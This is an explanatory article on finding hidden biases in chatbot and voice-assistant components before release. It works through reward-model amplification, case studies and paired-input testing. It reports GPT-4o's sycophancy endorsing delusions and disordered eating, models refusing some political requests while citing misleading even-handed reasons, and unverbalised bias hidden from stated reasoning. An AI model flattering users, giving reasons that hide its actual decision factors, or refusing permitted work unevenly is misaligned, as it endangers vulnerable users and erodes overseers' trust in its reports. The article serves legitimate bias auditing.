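# Detecting hidden biases in the learned parts of chatbots and voice assistants before release

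## What a hidden bias is, and which parts of a conversational system can learn one

A conversational system is a computer program that people use in ordinary language, either by typing (a chatbot such as ChatGPT) or by speaking (a voice assistant such as Apple's Siri). Programmers write explicit rules for some of its behaviour, but most of it comes from learned components. Developers train each component on a large set of examples, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until it reproduces the patterns in those examples. Some of those patterns are unwelcome. A hidden bias is a systematic skew in the system's behaviour that came from the data, that the makers did not intend, and that neither ordinary use nor standard tests reveal. After release, a hidden bias can affect many people before anyone notices it, so developers and regulators want to find it earlier.

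### The path of a spoken question

Suppose a tenant asks a voice assistant whether a landlord may keep a deposit. Earlier products typically pass the request through a chain of separate parts, a design that *Scalable Context Orchestration for Serving LLMs Over Voice* (2026) describes along with its successors. First, a small model detects when the tenant has stopped talking. A speech recogniser then converts the sound into a transcript. Developers train recognisers on recordings paired with transcripts, so the choice of speakers determines how many examples of each accent the recogniser learns from. Large technology companies usually build their own recogniser, while smaller firms rent one or download an open one.

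A safety filter, a classifier that marks text as harmful, may screen the transcript first. It learns from texts that people or other models have labelled harmful or harmless. Some makers buy their filter from a vendor of moderation software. Others train several. Apple, for example, mentioned separate guardrail models for different languages when it described the models behind the new Siri in June 2026. The language of the training examples matters because safety data have mostly been in a single language, such as English, as Wang (2024) pointed out in *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models*.

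The system may then look up documents, perhaps a page on tenancy law. A retrieval component ranks documents by how well they match the question, and it usually learned this from questions paired with passages that answer them. Whoever runs the assistant supplies the documents. According to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026), the new Siri uses software called an orchestrator, which draws on an index of the user's own content and on Apple's World Knowledge Service for current events. The orchestrator also chooses which of several models will handle the request, depending on how complex it is and how much personal context it requires. Two phrasings of one question may therefore go to different models.

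The language model receives the transcript, any retrieved documents, the earlier conversation and the company's standing instructions, and it produces an answer one piece of a word at a time. An output filter, which works like the input filter, screens the answer, and a speech synthesiser reads it aloud. *ChipChat* (2025) notes that mistakes in early components spread to later ones and grow. If the recogniser misses the "not" in the tenant's question, the language model will give a fluent answer to the wrong question.

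Newer assistants merge some of these parts. *FireRedChat* (2025) describes a voice system built in two versions, one with a separate recogniser and one with a single audio language model that replaces both the recogniser and the language model. Its audio model was trained on collections for speech recognition, emotion recognition and sound classification, and then on 250,000 dialogues voiced by a speech synthesiser. That last stage therefore included no speech unlike the synthesiser's voices. Merging does not always change behaviour much. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared merged models with matching chains of separate parts and found that one, Ultravox, was almost indistinguishable from its chain, while another, Qwen2-Audio, behaved quite differently. Merging also removes the intermediate transcript, which is a convenient place to check whether the system got the words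 right.

### How developers train the language model

Most companies keep the training of their language models private, but the Allen Institute for AI has published nearly everything about how it trained its own. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the training stages in order.

Training starts with a base model, which learns only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in existing text. Olmo 3's base model learned from up to 5.9 trillion tokens, largely from crawled sources and academic PDFs. A base model continues text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions. Before training Olmo 3 as an assistant, its developers trained it on another 100 billion tokens chosen for mathematics, code and general knowledge. They deliberately included some instructions and worked reasoning, so even a base model may already have learned some assistant behaviour.

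The developer then fine-tunes the base model by training it further on examples of requests with good answers. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), whose experiments copied most of the Olmo 3 recipe, reports 2.1 million examples for this stage, about 302,000 of them from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. The next stage uses preference data, which record which of two answers somebody preferred. The same recipe has 150,000 such pairs. These stages use far less data than pre-training. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) counts 45 billion tokens for everything after the base model, less than 1% of the 5.93 trillion used in pre-training.

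The preferences may come from paid raters or from another model. Juzek and Ward (2025) note in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* that technology companies often recruit raters in the Global South. For Apertus 1.5, an open model from Swiss public institutions, Xu, Turki and colleagues had a judge model score a pool of machine-written answers and built the preference pairs from the scores (*Apertus 1.5*, 2026). Many developers train a reward model on the pairs so that it can score any answer, then adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher. Olmo 3 and Apertus 1.5 use direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. This leaves one fewer component to examine, but the assistant still learns the preferences.

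Few organisations can afford to train a large base model, and the company that puts its name on an assistant may have used another company's models to build it. Google (2026) announced jointly with Apple that Apple's next models would be based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology. Apple's executives later described the arrangement more narrowly. According to MacRumors, they said that Apple uses none of the Gemini models that Google deploys to its customers, but refined its own models on outputs from Gemini. A bias in the answers of one company's model could pass into another company's product this way, without either company deliberately adding it.

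### How a regularity in the data becomes a learned bias

In an invented example, a developer collects 1,000 pairs of answers and asks raters to choose the better one in each pair. In 800 pairs, the word "notably" appears in both answers or in neither. In the remaining 200, exactly one answer contains it, and the raters choose that answer 120 times and the other 80 times. No rater cares about the word, but the more careful writers happened to use it more.

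The developer now trains a reward model on these choices. The usual formula, which Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, set out, turns the difference between two scores into a probability that the raters prefer answer A to answer B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

It is easier to detect a word in a text than to measure how careful the text is. Suppose the reward model relies on the word "notably" alone. To reproduce the raters' 120 choices out of 200, it must give the word a bonus $b$ for which the formula yields 0.6, so $b = \ln(120/80) \approx 0.41$. Every answer that contains the word then gets 0.41 extra points, including careless ones.

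The raters favored "notably" by only 60 to 40, but of two otherwise equal answers, the one with the word now scores higher every time. Developers commonly penalize the assistant for drifting from the fine-tuned model, and they set the strength of this penalty with a number $\beta$. If the word has no other effect on the score, the best compromise between score and penalty multiplies the odds of using it by $e^{b/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the multiplier is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. An assistant that used "notably" in 10% of its answers before this stage would use it in about 87% afterwards, even though every step worked as designed.

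Something close to this seems to happen with real words. Juzek and Ward had two versions of Meta's small Llama 3.2 model, the base model and the finished assistant, continue the same 9,853 scientific abstracts, each cut in half. The base model used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words and the assistant 51.4 times. They then recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, to choose between pairs of abstracts that differed in how many such favoured words they contained. In the 4,039 ratings that survived quality checks, people chose the version with more of these words 52.4% of the time. That preference is slight, which fits amplification. But when the version with more favoured words included "nuanced", the word whose use had increased most, people chose it only 46.6% of the time, which fits amplification badly. The two Llama versions also differ in more than preference training, so the comparison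 makes preferences a likely cause of the habit but doesn't prove it.

Reward models learn other regularities of this kind, including answer length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that chosen answers tend to be longer and that training greatly amplifies the skew.

### A tilt and an injustice

A preference for the word "notably" does little harm, but the same arithmetic would apply if the regularity concerned a dialect, a first name or a religion. In those cases, the word "bias" can mean two things. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them. A bias in the descriptive sense is any systematic shift in decisions caused by the presence or absence of some attribute, while a bias in the normative sense is unfairness or discrimination.

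One of their own findings shows why the distinction matters. They gave Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, pairs of loan applications with identical financial details but different stated religious affiliations. The model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Statistics can establish that this tilt exists, but whether it wrongs the other applicants is a question for lenders, courts and the public. In a hiring test, one model favoured candidates with better Spanish, which could be sensible for a customer desk job in Miami but arbitrary for a warehouse job in Norway. A detection method can find tilts, but people have to judge which ones are unfair, and that takes more work when the method reports many of them.

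### What keeps a bias out of sight

Some biases are rare. A filter may misfire only on one unusual phrase, and a tester who never types that phrase will miss the error. Others are common but confined to one group or topic. When Wang tested language models in ten languages, every model gave unsafe responses significantly more often to non-English queries than to English ones. A team testing only in English would miss a problem that users writing in other languages encounter regularly.

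A bias can also affect everyone, but only slightly each time. The bias in the loan experiment amounts to 37 decisions in 1,000. No single approval or refusal looks odd, so the pattern shows only when someone compares decisions across many matched pairs.

Finally, the bias may not appear in the reasons a model states, even when the model writes out step-by-step reasoning before its answer, as many current models do. In the loan experiment, the model's reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases in which the decision flipped. In one pair, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one version and as acceptable in the other. Arcuschin and colleagues use the term "unverbalised bias" for a factor that changes decisions without being cited as a reason for them.

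These conditions often occur together, and all of them depend on who has looked for the bias and how. A bias that one company's tests miss may be obvious to another company that tests for it.

### From public chat to the weights

Black-box testing uses only the answers a system gives to chosen inputs. White-box inspection examines a model's weights or its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. There are several levels of access between having only a chat window and having the weights.

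| Access | What a tester can do with it | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Public chat | Send requests and read the answers that come out of the whole system, filters included | Anyone |
| Raw text completion | Have the base model continue a text, without the assistant training on top | The developer; anyone, if the base model is public |
| Single components | Send recordings to the recogniser alone, texts to a filter alone, or answers to a reward model alone | The developer; outside evaluators by agreement |
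| Training data | Search and count the examples from which a component learned | The developer; anyone, for open projects such as Olmo 3 and Apertus 1.5 |
| Weights | Read and alter activations, or train the model further to see what emerges | The developer; anyone, if the weights are public |

The levels of access in the table are not strictly cumulative. Many companies publish a model's weights but keep its training data secret, so an outsider can have the access in the last row without the access in the row above it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) accordingly puts data, documentation and source code in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) does the same. Testing a single component also falls partly under both definitions. A tester who sends 500 sentences to a filter and reads its verdicts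 is doing black-box testing of the filter, but she needs access inside the system that a chat window does not provide.

Many authors call access between black-box and white-box "grey-box", but they disagree on what it includes. Casper and colleagues use it to mean a limited view of a model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds the safety filters' verdicts, but counts the ability to switch those filters off as black-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the term for access to logs, standing instructions and retrieval stores, without any model internals. The typical holder of this kind of access is a company that has built its product on somebody else's model. The table uses plain names to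 avoid this confusion.

### Two claims about early discovery

Much of the dispute over access concerns two claims. The first is that finding hidden biases before release requires examining what the separate components have learned. Casper and colleagues supply much of the reasoning for this, arguing for example that black-box access conceals which subsystems a system has and prevents auditors from studying its filters on their own. The second claim is that testing answers alone makes discovery slow and often delays it until the public is already using the system. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favorable to black-box access, describing it as the minimum that any audit requires and citing as an advantage that the results reflect how the system would behave in practice.

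The strength of the claim about necessity depends on what "inspection" covers. It could mean testing each component separately, searching the training data, or examining the weights, and evidence that one of these is necessary may not support the same claim about the others. The claim would be false if testers who saw only the system's answers regularly found such biases before release. The claim about delay needs dates for when a component acquired the bias, when the product was released, and when somebody first noticed the bias.

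## Reports of biases found after release

Companies rarely publish the dates that would show how late a hidden bias was found. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has come close to doing so twice, in a 2025 account of flattery and a 2026 account of goblins. For most other products, the evidence comes from outsiders who test a chatbot after release and see only its answers.

### Tay and Lee Luda

Public failures of this kind predate today's language models. Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after it had posted racist and antisemitic messages. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack. Many of the messages were copies of what users had written, because users had discovered that Tay would repeat anything on request. Copying does not explain all of the offensive posts, since some answered innocent questions. But users supplied much of the material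 after release, so a tester could have found the weakness beforehand but not the messages users later sent.

Lee Luda, a chatbot from the South Korean start-up Scatter Lab, is a better example of a bias learned in training. Scatter Lab released it in late December 2020 and suspended it about three weeks later, after users shared its contemptuous remarks about lesbians and other minorities. The company had built it from private messages that people had submitted to another of its apps, so the contempt probably came from those messages. However, some users tried to provoke the chatbot, and screenshots seldom show how much provocation came first. The clearest official finding concerned privacy. South Korea's data protection regulator fined Scatter Lab in April 2021 over its use of the messages.

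### Flattery in GPT-4o, April 2025

In April 2025 the default model in ChatGPT was GPT-4o. OpenAI retrained it from time to time to adjust its personality and make it more helpful, and one of these updates made it sycophantic, which is the field's word for excessively flattering and agreeable. It praised poor ideas, and it also endorsed users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the sequence of events day by day:

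- **Before April 24:** The candidate model does well in OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions. It also does well in an A/B test, in which a small group of users tries the new version. Some of the company's expert testers report that its behaviour feels slightly off. OpenAI decides to launch.
- **Thursday, April 24:** OpenAI starts sending the update to users, and it finishes on Friday.
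- **Sunday, April 27:** After two days of watching feedback, the company concludes that the behaviour is not what it wanted. Late that night it changes the model's standing instructions to limit the damage.
- **Monday, April 28:** OpenAI begins to restore the previous version, which takes about 24 hours.
- **Friday, May 2:** It publishes the full account.

OpenAI combines several reward signals in training, and the April update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes in ChatGPT. Other changes involved the model's memory of earlier conversations and newer training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

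Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.30 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the gap by 0.12 points towards flattery. The formula from the "notably" example, $e^{b/\beta}$ with $\beta = 0.1$, gives the factor by which training multiplies the odds of the flattering answer. That factor is $e^{-3}$, or about 0.05, for the original training; $e^{-1.8}$, or about 0.17, with one change; and $e^{0.6}$, or about 1.8, with all three. Training therefore still discourages flattery after one change but encourages it after all three. Even one change more than triples the odds of flattery compared with the original training, so engineers who tested the changes separately could have foreseen the problem if they had counted flattering answers.

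OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured it, and nobody had asked the expert testers to look for it. The A/B test also relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, the same kind of data that had gone into the new reward signal. If users vote for flattery, a model trained on their votes will flatter them and then do well in a test that counts votes.

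Only the expert testers noticed a problem, and OpenAI overruled them because users in the A/B test liked the model. It later called this the wrong decision and added tests for flattery to its release process.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's specification of how its models should behave has an entire section against sycophancy. OpenAI nevertheless released a model that broke this rule. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, Adler concluded that OpenAI had not run the right tests and asked what those tests would have shown.

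VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the chatbot was supporting delusions and destructive ideas. AI experts and former executives were among those raising concerns. OpenAI's standard tests had missed the flattery, but ordinary users noticed it within a weekend. Because flattery is visible in answers, a few hundred well-chosen questions might have exposed it without access to weights or reward scores. This weakens the case that finding a bias requires looking inside the model.

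It is harder to show that a chatbot's behaviour caused harm than to show that the behaviour occurred. For example, *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites an exchange from Bloomberg in which a user claimed to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT supplied lines celebrating hunger, but the user was only pretending to have the disorder.

The reply quoted in *The User Is Always… a Genius!* is alarming, but the person who received it was not ill. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* also describes the updated model endorsing harmful statements. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that such conversations can cause distress and said that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. With that many users, an update can reach many vulnerable people in a few days, but nobody has published a count of the people this one hurt.

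### Goblins, November 2025 to April 2026

The second episode concerns a much smaller habit of OpenAI's models, which had begun to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company found the cause.

OpenAI first clearly noticed ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, although the habit may have started earlier. Users were complaining that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff began to check for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the model mention goblins a few times asked them to include "goblin" and "gremlin" in the check. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. Nobody found the increases especially alarming, and OpenAI did not pursue them further for a few months.

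With GPT-5.4, both users and staff noticed a bigger increase, and OpenAI looked again. This time it broke down the mentions by the personality that users had selected in ChatGPT's settings. One option, "Nerdy", came with standing instructions to be playful and to undercut pretension. It accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The rate of mentions per response was therefore far higher under Nerdy than elsewhere:

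$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx 78$$

A tester who used only the other settings would have met goblins about one seventy-eighth as often as a Nerdy user did.

The instructions explained some of the playfulness but not why the habit was growing from one model to the next. OpenAI suspected that training was the cause. The company used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers written by the model during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that did not. It then checked how each reward signal had scored the two groups. The signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, giving higher scores to the creature answers in 76.2% of the datasets. If its scores had been unrelated to creatures and to anything that tends to accompany them, the creature answers would have scored higher in about half.

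That comparison has the same ambiguity as the invented "notably" example. The answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and the signal may have been rewarding the playfulness. The trained model ends up much the same either way, because it learns whatever raises its score.

OpenAI had applied this reward only under the Nerdy instructions, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion with and without them during training. This is roughly what would happen if training had raised the odds of the word by the same factor everywhere, leaving it rare where it had been rare before. OpenAI also described how the habit could persist. Developers reuse a model's answers as examples for later fine-tuning, so a tic rewarded in one round of training can enter the data for the next. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins.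 The investigation also found other overused creatures, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. Employees noticed as soon as they tried GPT-5.5 in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress mentions of the creatures. OpenAI published its explanation about five months after the first count, and by then the habit had passed to another generation of models.

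Inspecting a component was useful here, but it came late in the investigation. Users' complaints and simple word counts revealed the tic, and the breakdown by personality narrowed the search. The investigators then used reward scores to find the cause. The tic was also easy to detect because a computer can count the word "goblin" in millions of answers. A tendency to give one group of people more discouraging advice is harder to detect because there is no single word to search for.

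### Reluctance to criticise restrictive governments

Outside auditors usually lack access to rewards and training data, so they compare answers. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026) is a large example. The Board is an independent body that reviews content decisions at Meta, the owner of Facebook. It wanted to know whether language models refuse to criticise governments that punish criticism.

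The researchers tested ten models from six companies in March 2026. They chose five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). For each place they picked four targets, such as a named leader or the government as a whole. For each target they wrote one prompt requesting a protest flyer, one requesting a satirical limerick, three requesting yes-or-no opinions and two requesting texts involving violence. They sent each prompt to each model five times, making 14,000 requests, of which 13,524 produced a usable response. They wrote in English, sent the requests from Australia and switched off the hosting companies' additional safety filters so that any refusals came from the models themselves.

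The models refused 14% of requests for flyers and limericks about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. In the pooled figures, the odds of refusal were about 3.2 times as high for the restrictive places. The Board estimated a factor of 8.6 after allowing for differences among models, places and targets. The 95% interval is wide, from 2.8 to 27, partly because there were only ten places to compare.

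The average conceals large differences between models:

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast (xAI) | 0% | 0% |

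Google's two models behaved quite differently, so a single company-wide rule is an unlikely explanation for Gemini 3 Pro's refusals.

The reasons models gave were often misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined four of five requests for a flyer against Turkey's president, once explaining that it would not target any political figure, "regardless of country". But it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. A user who saw only the refusal would have thought the policy was even-handed. The bias became visible only when someone compared the responses to the same request about different leaders.

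Whether restrictive laws are the cause is another matter. Taiwan has strong protections for speech but had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan, against 7.5% for the other permissive places. This looks more like caution about a sensitive topic than obedience to a law. (The Board's model-by-model figures for Taiwan need care: the table gives Gemini 3 Flash a 25% refusal rate, although the text reports that it never refused. The numbers match the text if the Google and DeepSeek labels trade places and the two OpenAI labels do too. The Claude figures are consistent.)

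The flyer prompt also began with a statement that there was a protest in the country concerned. A model may reasonably connect such a request with someone who could go to prison for it. The Board worries about demonstrators in Brisbane who want to protest against events in China, but the prompt did not mention Brisbane. When models gave opinions, 57% of the 232 answers that advised against protesting in the restrictive places mentioned risk in the accompanying reasoning, compared with 12% of the 145 such answers about the permissive places. Limericks are less dangerous than flyers, and models refused them less often, but the Board's headline figure combines the two.

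The Board acknowledges that it cannot determine the cause from answers alone, and lists biases in training data, later alignment training and deliberate restrictions as possibilities. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), an Associated Press report, mentions a study published in *Nature* in May which found that American models are vulnerable to foreign influence through non-English training data that governments have shaped. ChatGPT said China is not generally considered a democracy when asked in English, but said that it depends on the definition when asked in Chinese. The researchers found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots. The Board used only English, so its results cannot show whether the same mechanism produced the refusals.

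### Political slant in the *Washington Post*'s test

In June 2026 Kevin Schaul of the *Washington Post* asked six models political questions written by researchers, requesting 30-word answers and leaving personalisation off. A reporter judged whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* reports that OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, only right-leaning ones in 3%, and both in 17%. DeepSeek's gave only left-leaning arguments in 70%, Anthropic's Claude in 43%, and Grok in 40%, although Grok also gave only right-leaning arguments in 33%. Google's Gemini presented both sides in 93%. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab markets as conservative, gave exclusively left-leaning answers half the time.

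The test was small. OpenAI's model gave one purely right-leaning answer, which made up 3% of its total, and this implies about 30 questions. Classifying one answer differently would change a model's score by about three percentage points.

The wording of the request mattered more. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a replication posted on the forum LessWrong, first found a similar figure for Claude, which gave only left-wing arguments in 38.0% of its answers.

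*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* reports that removing the word limit cut this to 16.7%, and removing all the standing instructions cut it to 9.3%. It fell to zero without the questions classed as fringe in the replication. With those questions excluded, GPT-5.5 gave left-only answers 15.8% of the time and both sides 81.1% of the time.

These results undermine the claim that the chatbots usually give one-sided answers, but they do not make the first measurement meaningless. A model limited to 30 words often has to choose which argument to include, and consistently choosing the same side is a bias even if longer answers include the other side. This could matter in practice, since a voice assistant usually speaks only a sentence or two. Anthropic told the *Post* that it tests extensively for bias before every launch. Careful testing that uses only long answers could still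 miss bias in short ones.

What counts as a tilt is also disputed. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* argues that on some of the topics the right-leaning position conflicts with scientific consensus or universal human rights, so balance would mean distorting facts. The article suggests that Grok leans left because it learned from the same data as its competitors, or from their outputs. It also suggests that deliberate intervention may explain Grok's answers on transgender rights, which took only the right-leaning side, in line with the public stance of its owner, Elon Musk. Both explanations are plausible guesses. Only an inherited slant would be a hidden bias, but a deliberately inserted one could produce identical answers.

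### How long discovery took

| Case | When the bias arose | Who noticed | Time to discovery | Documented harm | Did inspecting a component find the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | Largely after release, through users' messages | Users | Less than a day | Racist and antisemitic posts | No published inspection |
| Lee Luda | Probably in training on private messages | Users | Within three weeks | Contemptuous remarks about minorities; a separate privacy violation | The regulator examined the data for privacy, not bias |
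| GPT-4o flattery | Training for the April 2025 update | Expert testers, vaguely; then users | Three days from the start of the rollout | Dangerous encouragement in published examples; no count of people hurt | No; OpenAI inferred it from the changes it had made |
| Goblins | Reward training, by November 2025 at the latest | Users and a safety researcher | Weeks to count the words, months to find the cause | None beyond irritation | Yes, by comparing reward scores |
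| Refusals to criticise governments | Unknown | Oversight Board | Over nine months from one model's version date to publication | Refusals in tests; no identified victims | No; the Board had only answers |
| Political slant | Unknown | Earlier researchers, then the *Washington Post* | Unknown | One-sided short answers in a test; no measured effect on users | No |

The "nine months" in the table refers to Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose version label is dated September 29, 2025. The Board ran its test about halfway through that period and spent the rest on analysis and publication. The figure measures the time until the public learned of the pattern, which Anthropic may have known about earlier.

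OpenAI recognised the blatant bias, flattery, within days but took months to understand the subtle one, a habit of mentioning goblins. This was partly because flattery affected conversations everywhere and upset people, whereas an occasional goblin could seem charming. Severity also affected how hard the company looked. It had clearly measured the goblin mentions in November but chose not to investigate, so the delay was partly a matter of priorities. Better access to the model would not have changed that decision, although an automatic comparison of reward scores might have made the investigation easy enough to run immediately.

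We cannot use these cases to calculate the share of biases that developers catch before release. Ten biases would reach the public whether developers had caught 990 of 1,000 or only 10 of 20, and the published record could look the same. Companies seldom announce the biases they catch in time, and nobody can report one that remains undiscovered. The recorded delays between release and discovery are probably too short as well, because a list compiled in 2026 cannot include a bias in a 2025 model that somebody will first notice in 2028.

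## Experiments that change one detail of the input

The Oversight Board exposed an uneven rule by requesting the same flyer about different leaders. A paired-input test uses the same idea with tighter control. The tester prepares two inputs that differ in only one detail, such as an applicant's name, and compares the system's responses. She repeats this with hundreds or thousands of pairs. The test needs only the system's responses, so a developer can run it before releasing the model.

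### Why a difference within pairs points to a cause

The method is older than chatbots. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2004 experiment in which researchers submitted fictitious applications for thousands of jobs. Applications with white-sounding names, such as Emily or Greg, received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names, such as Lakisha or Jamal.

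The researchers invented the applicants and assigned the names themselves, so differences in schooling or experience could not explain the gap, as they might have with real applicants. A language model suits this method even better than an employer does, because a tester can give it both versions of an application in separate conversations, and it processes the second with no memory of the first.

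Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may approve an application and then reject the same text a minute later. Some pairs will therefore get different decisions even if the changed detail has no influence. These chance differences should favor each version about equally often, so a large imbalance is evidence that the detail affects the decision. McNemar's test, published by Quinn McNemar in 1947, checks whether the imbalance is larger than chance would plausibly produce.

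Some illustrative counts reproduce the gap of 3.7 points in the loan experiment on religion. Suppose a model judges 2,500 pairs of applications and makes the same decision on both versions in 2,145 of them. In 224 pairs it approves only the applicant from a minority religion, and in 131 only the applicant from the majority religion. The gap in approval rates is (224 − 131)/2,500, or 3.7 percentage points, and the test statistic is

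$$\chi^2 = \frac{(224-131)^2}{224+131} = \frac{8{,}649}{355} \approx 24.4$$

If religion made no difference, a statistic this large would turn up less than once in a million tests. The method is this sensitive because the 2,145 pairs with matching decisions drop out of the formula. A survey of two separate groups of 2,500 applicants could find the same gap, with approval rates of 60.0% and 56.3%. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in about 0.8% of such surveys, because ordinary differences between applicants add noise.

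A significant result means that the changed words caused some of this model's decisions to change for this kind of application. It does not show how the model used those words. A single flipped pair proves little, even if its two explanations look damning side by side, because the flip may be accidental.

### Letting a model choose what to vary

Testers have mostly chosen the details themselves, starting from categories such as gender and race. BiasAsker (2023), an early automated tester for chatbots, generated its questions by combining lists of social groups with lists of biased properties. Arcuschin and colleagues went further in February 2026 and had a language model propose the details. Their procedure runs as follows:

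1. Software sorts the inputs for a task, such as 2,500 loan applications, into ten groups of similar texts and picks three from each.
2. OpenAI's o3 model reads these 30 inputs and lists details that might sway a biased person. It does not see any answers from the model under test.
3. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, rewrites each input in two versions for each detail, one that plays the detail up and one that removes or reverses it.
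4. GPT-5.2 rates up to 100 of the pairs for each detail. The researchers discard the detail unless at least 75% of the pairs change little else.
5. The model under test reasons in writing about each version and then gives a yes-or-no decision.
6. GPT-5-mini reads the reasoning. If it finds the detail cited as a reason in more than 30% of the flipped pairs, the researchers drop the detail, because the model is admitting to it. They drop a detail even earlier if the model already cites it in more than 30% of its answers to the original inputs.
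7. McNemar's test decides which of the remaining details had an effect.

Testing many details increases the risk of false alarms. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the loan task, 84 details reached the statistical stage. At the usual threshold of 5%, 84 harmless details would produce about four false alarms. The researchers therefore divided 5% by the number of details (the Bonferroni correction), which gives a threshold of about 0.06%. The paired result above is well below this threshold, but the result from the survey of separate groups would not meet it.

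They also wanted to stop early when the answer was clear, since every additional pair costs money. Checking the results repeatedly gives chance more opportunities to produce a striking imbalance, so they demanded stronger evidence at the earlier checks. If $z_1$ is the value that the square root of McNemar's statistic must reach once all the inputs are in, the value required after a share $t$ of them is

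$$z_t = \frac{z_1}{\sqrt{t}}$$

With 84 details, $z_1$, the z-score required after all the inputs have been tested, is about 3.4. The required score is 4.4 after 60% of the inputs and 12.1 after the first 200 of 2,500, which is practically impossible to reach. The researchers also stopped testing a detail once its simulated chance of ever reaching significance fell below 1%. Together these rules reduced the amount of testing by about a third compared with testing every detail on all the inputs.

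The exact choice of a 30% threshold affects few cases, because models tended to cite a detail either almost never or most of the time. Only about a tenth of the cases had rates between 20% and 40%. GPT-5-mini's reading of the reasoning was less dependable. It agreed with human judges on 84 of 100 samples and tended to see a detail cited where people did not, so the procedure discards some biases that really are hidden.

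### What the search found

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. They reported 52 unverbalised biases, ranging from 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points. Several are versions of the same bias, because the researchers counted a change of pronouns and a change of first name separately. The table gives a selection.

| Task | Model | Favoured version | Gap in acceptance |
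|---|---|---|---:|
| Hiring | Claude Sonnet 4 | Woman | 5.1 points |
| Hiring | QwQ-32B | Black candidate | 5.1 points |
| Hiring | QwQ-32B | Spanish speaker | 4.0 points |
| Loans | Claude Sonnet 4 | Ethnic minority applicant | 6.0 points |
| Loans | Gemma 3 27B | Flawless English | 4.8 points |
| Loans | Gemma 3 27B | Formal tone | 4.4 points |
| Loans | GPT-4.1 | Woman | 1.7 points |
| Admissions | QwQ-32B | Woman | 6.0 points |
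| Admissions | Gemma 3 12B | Minority-sounding name | 5.8 points |

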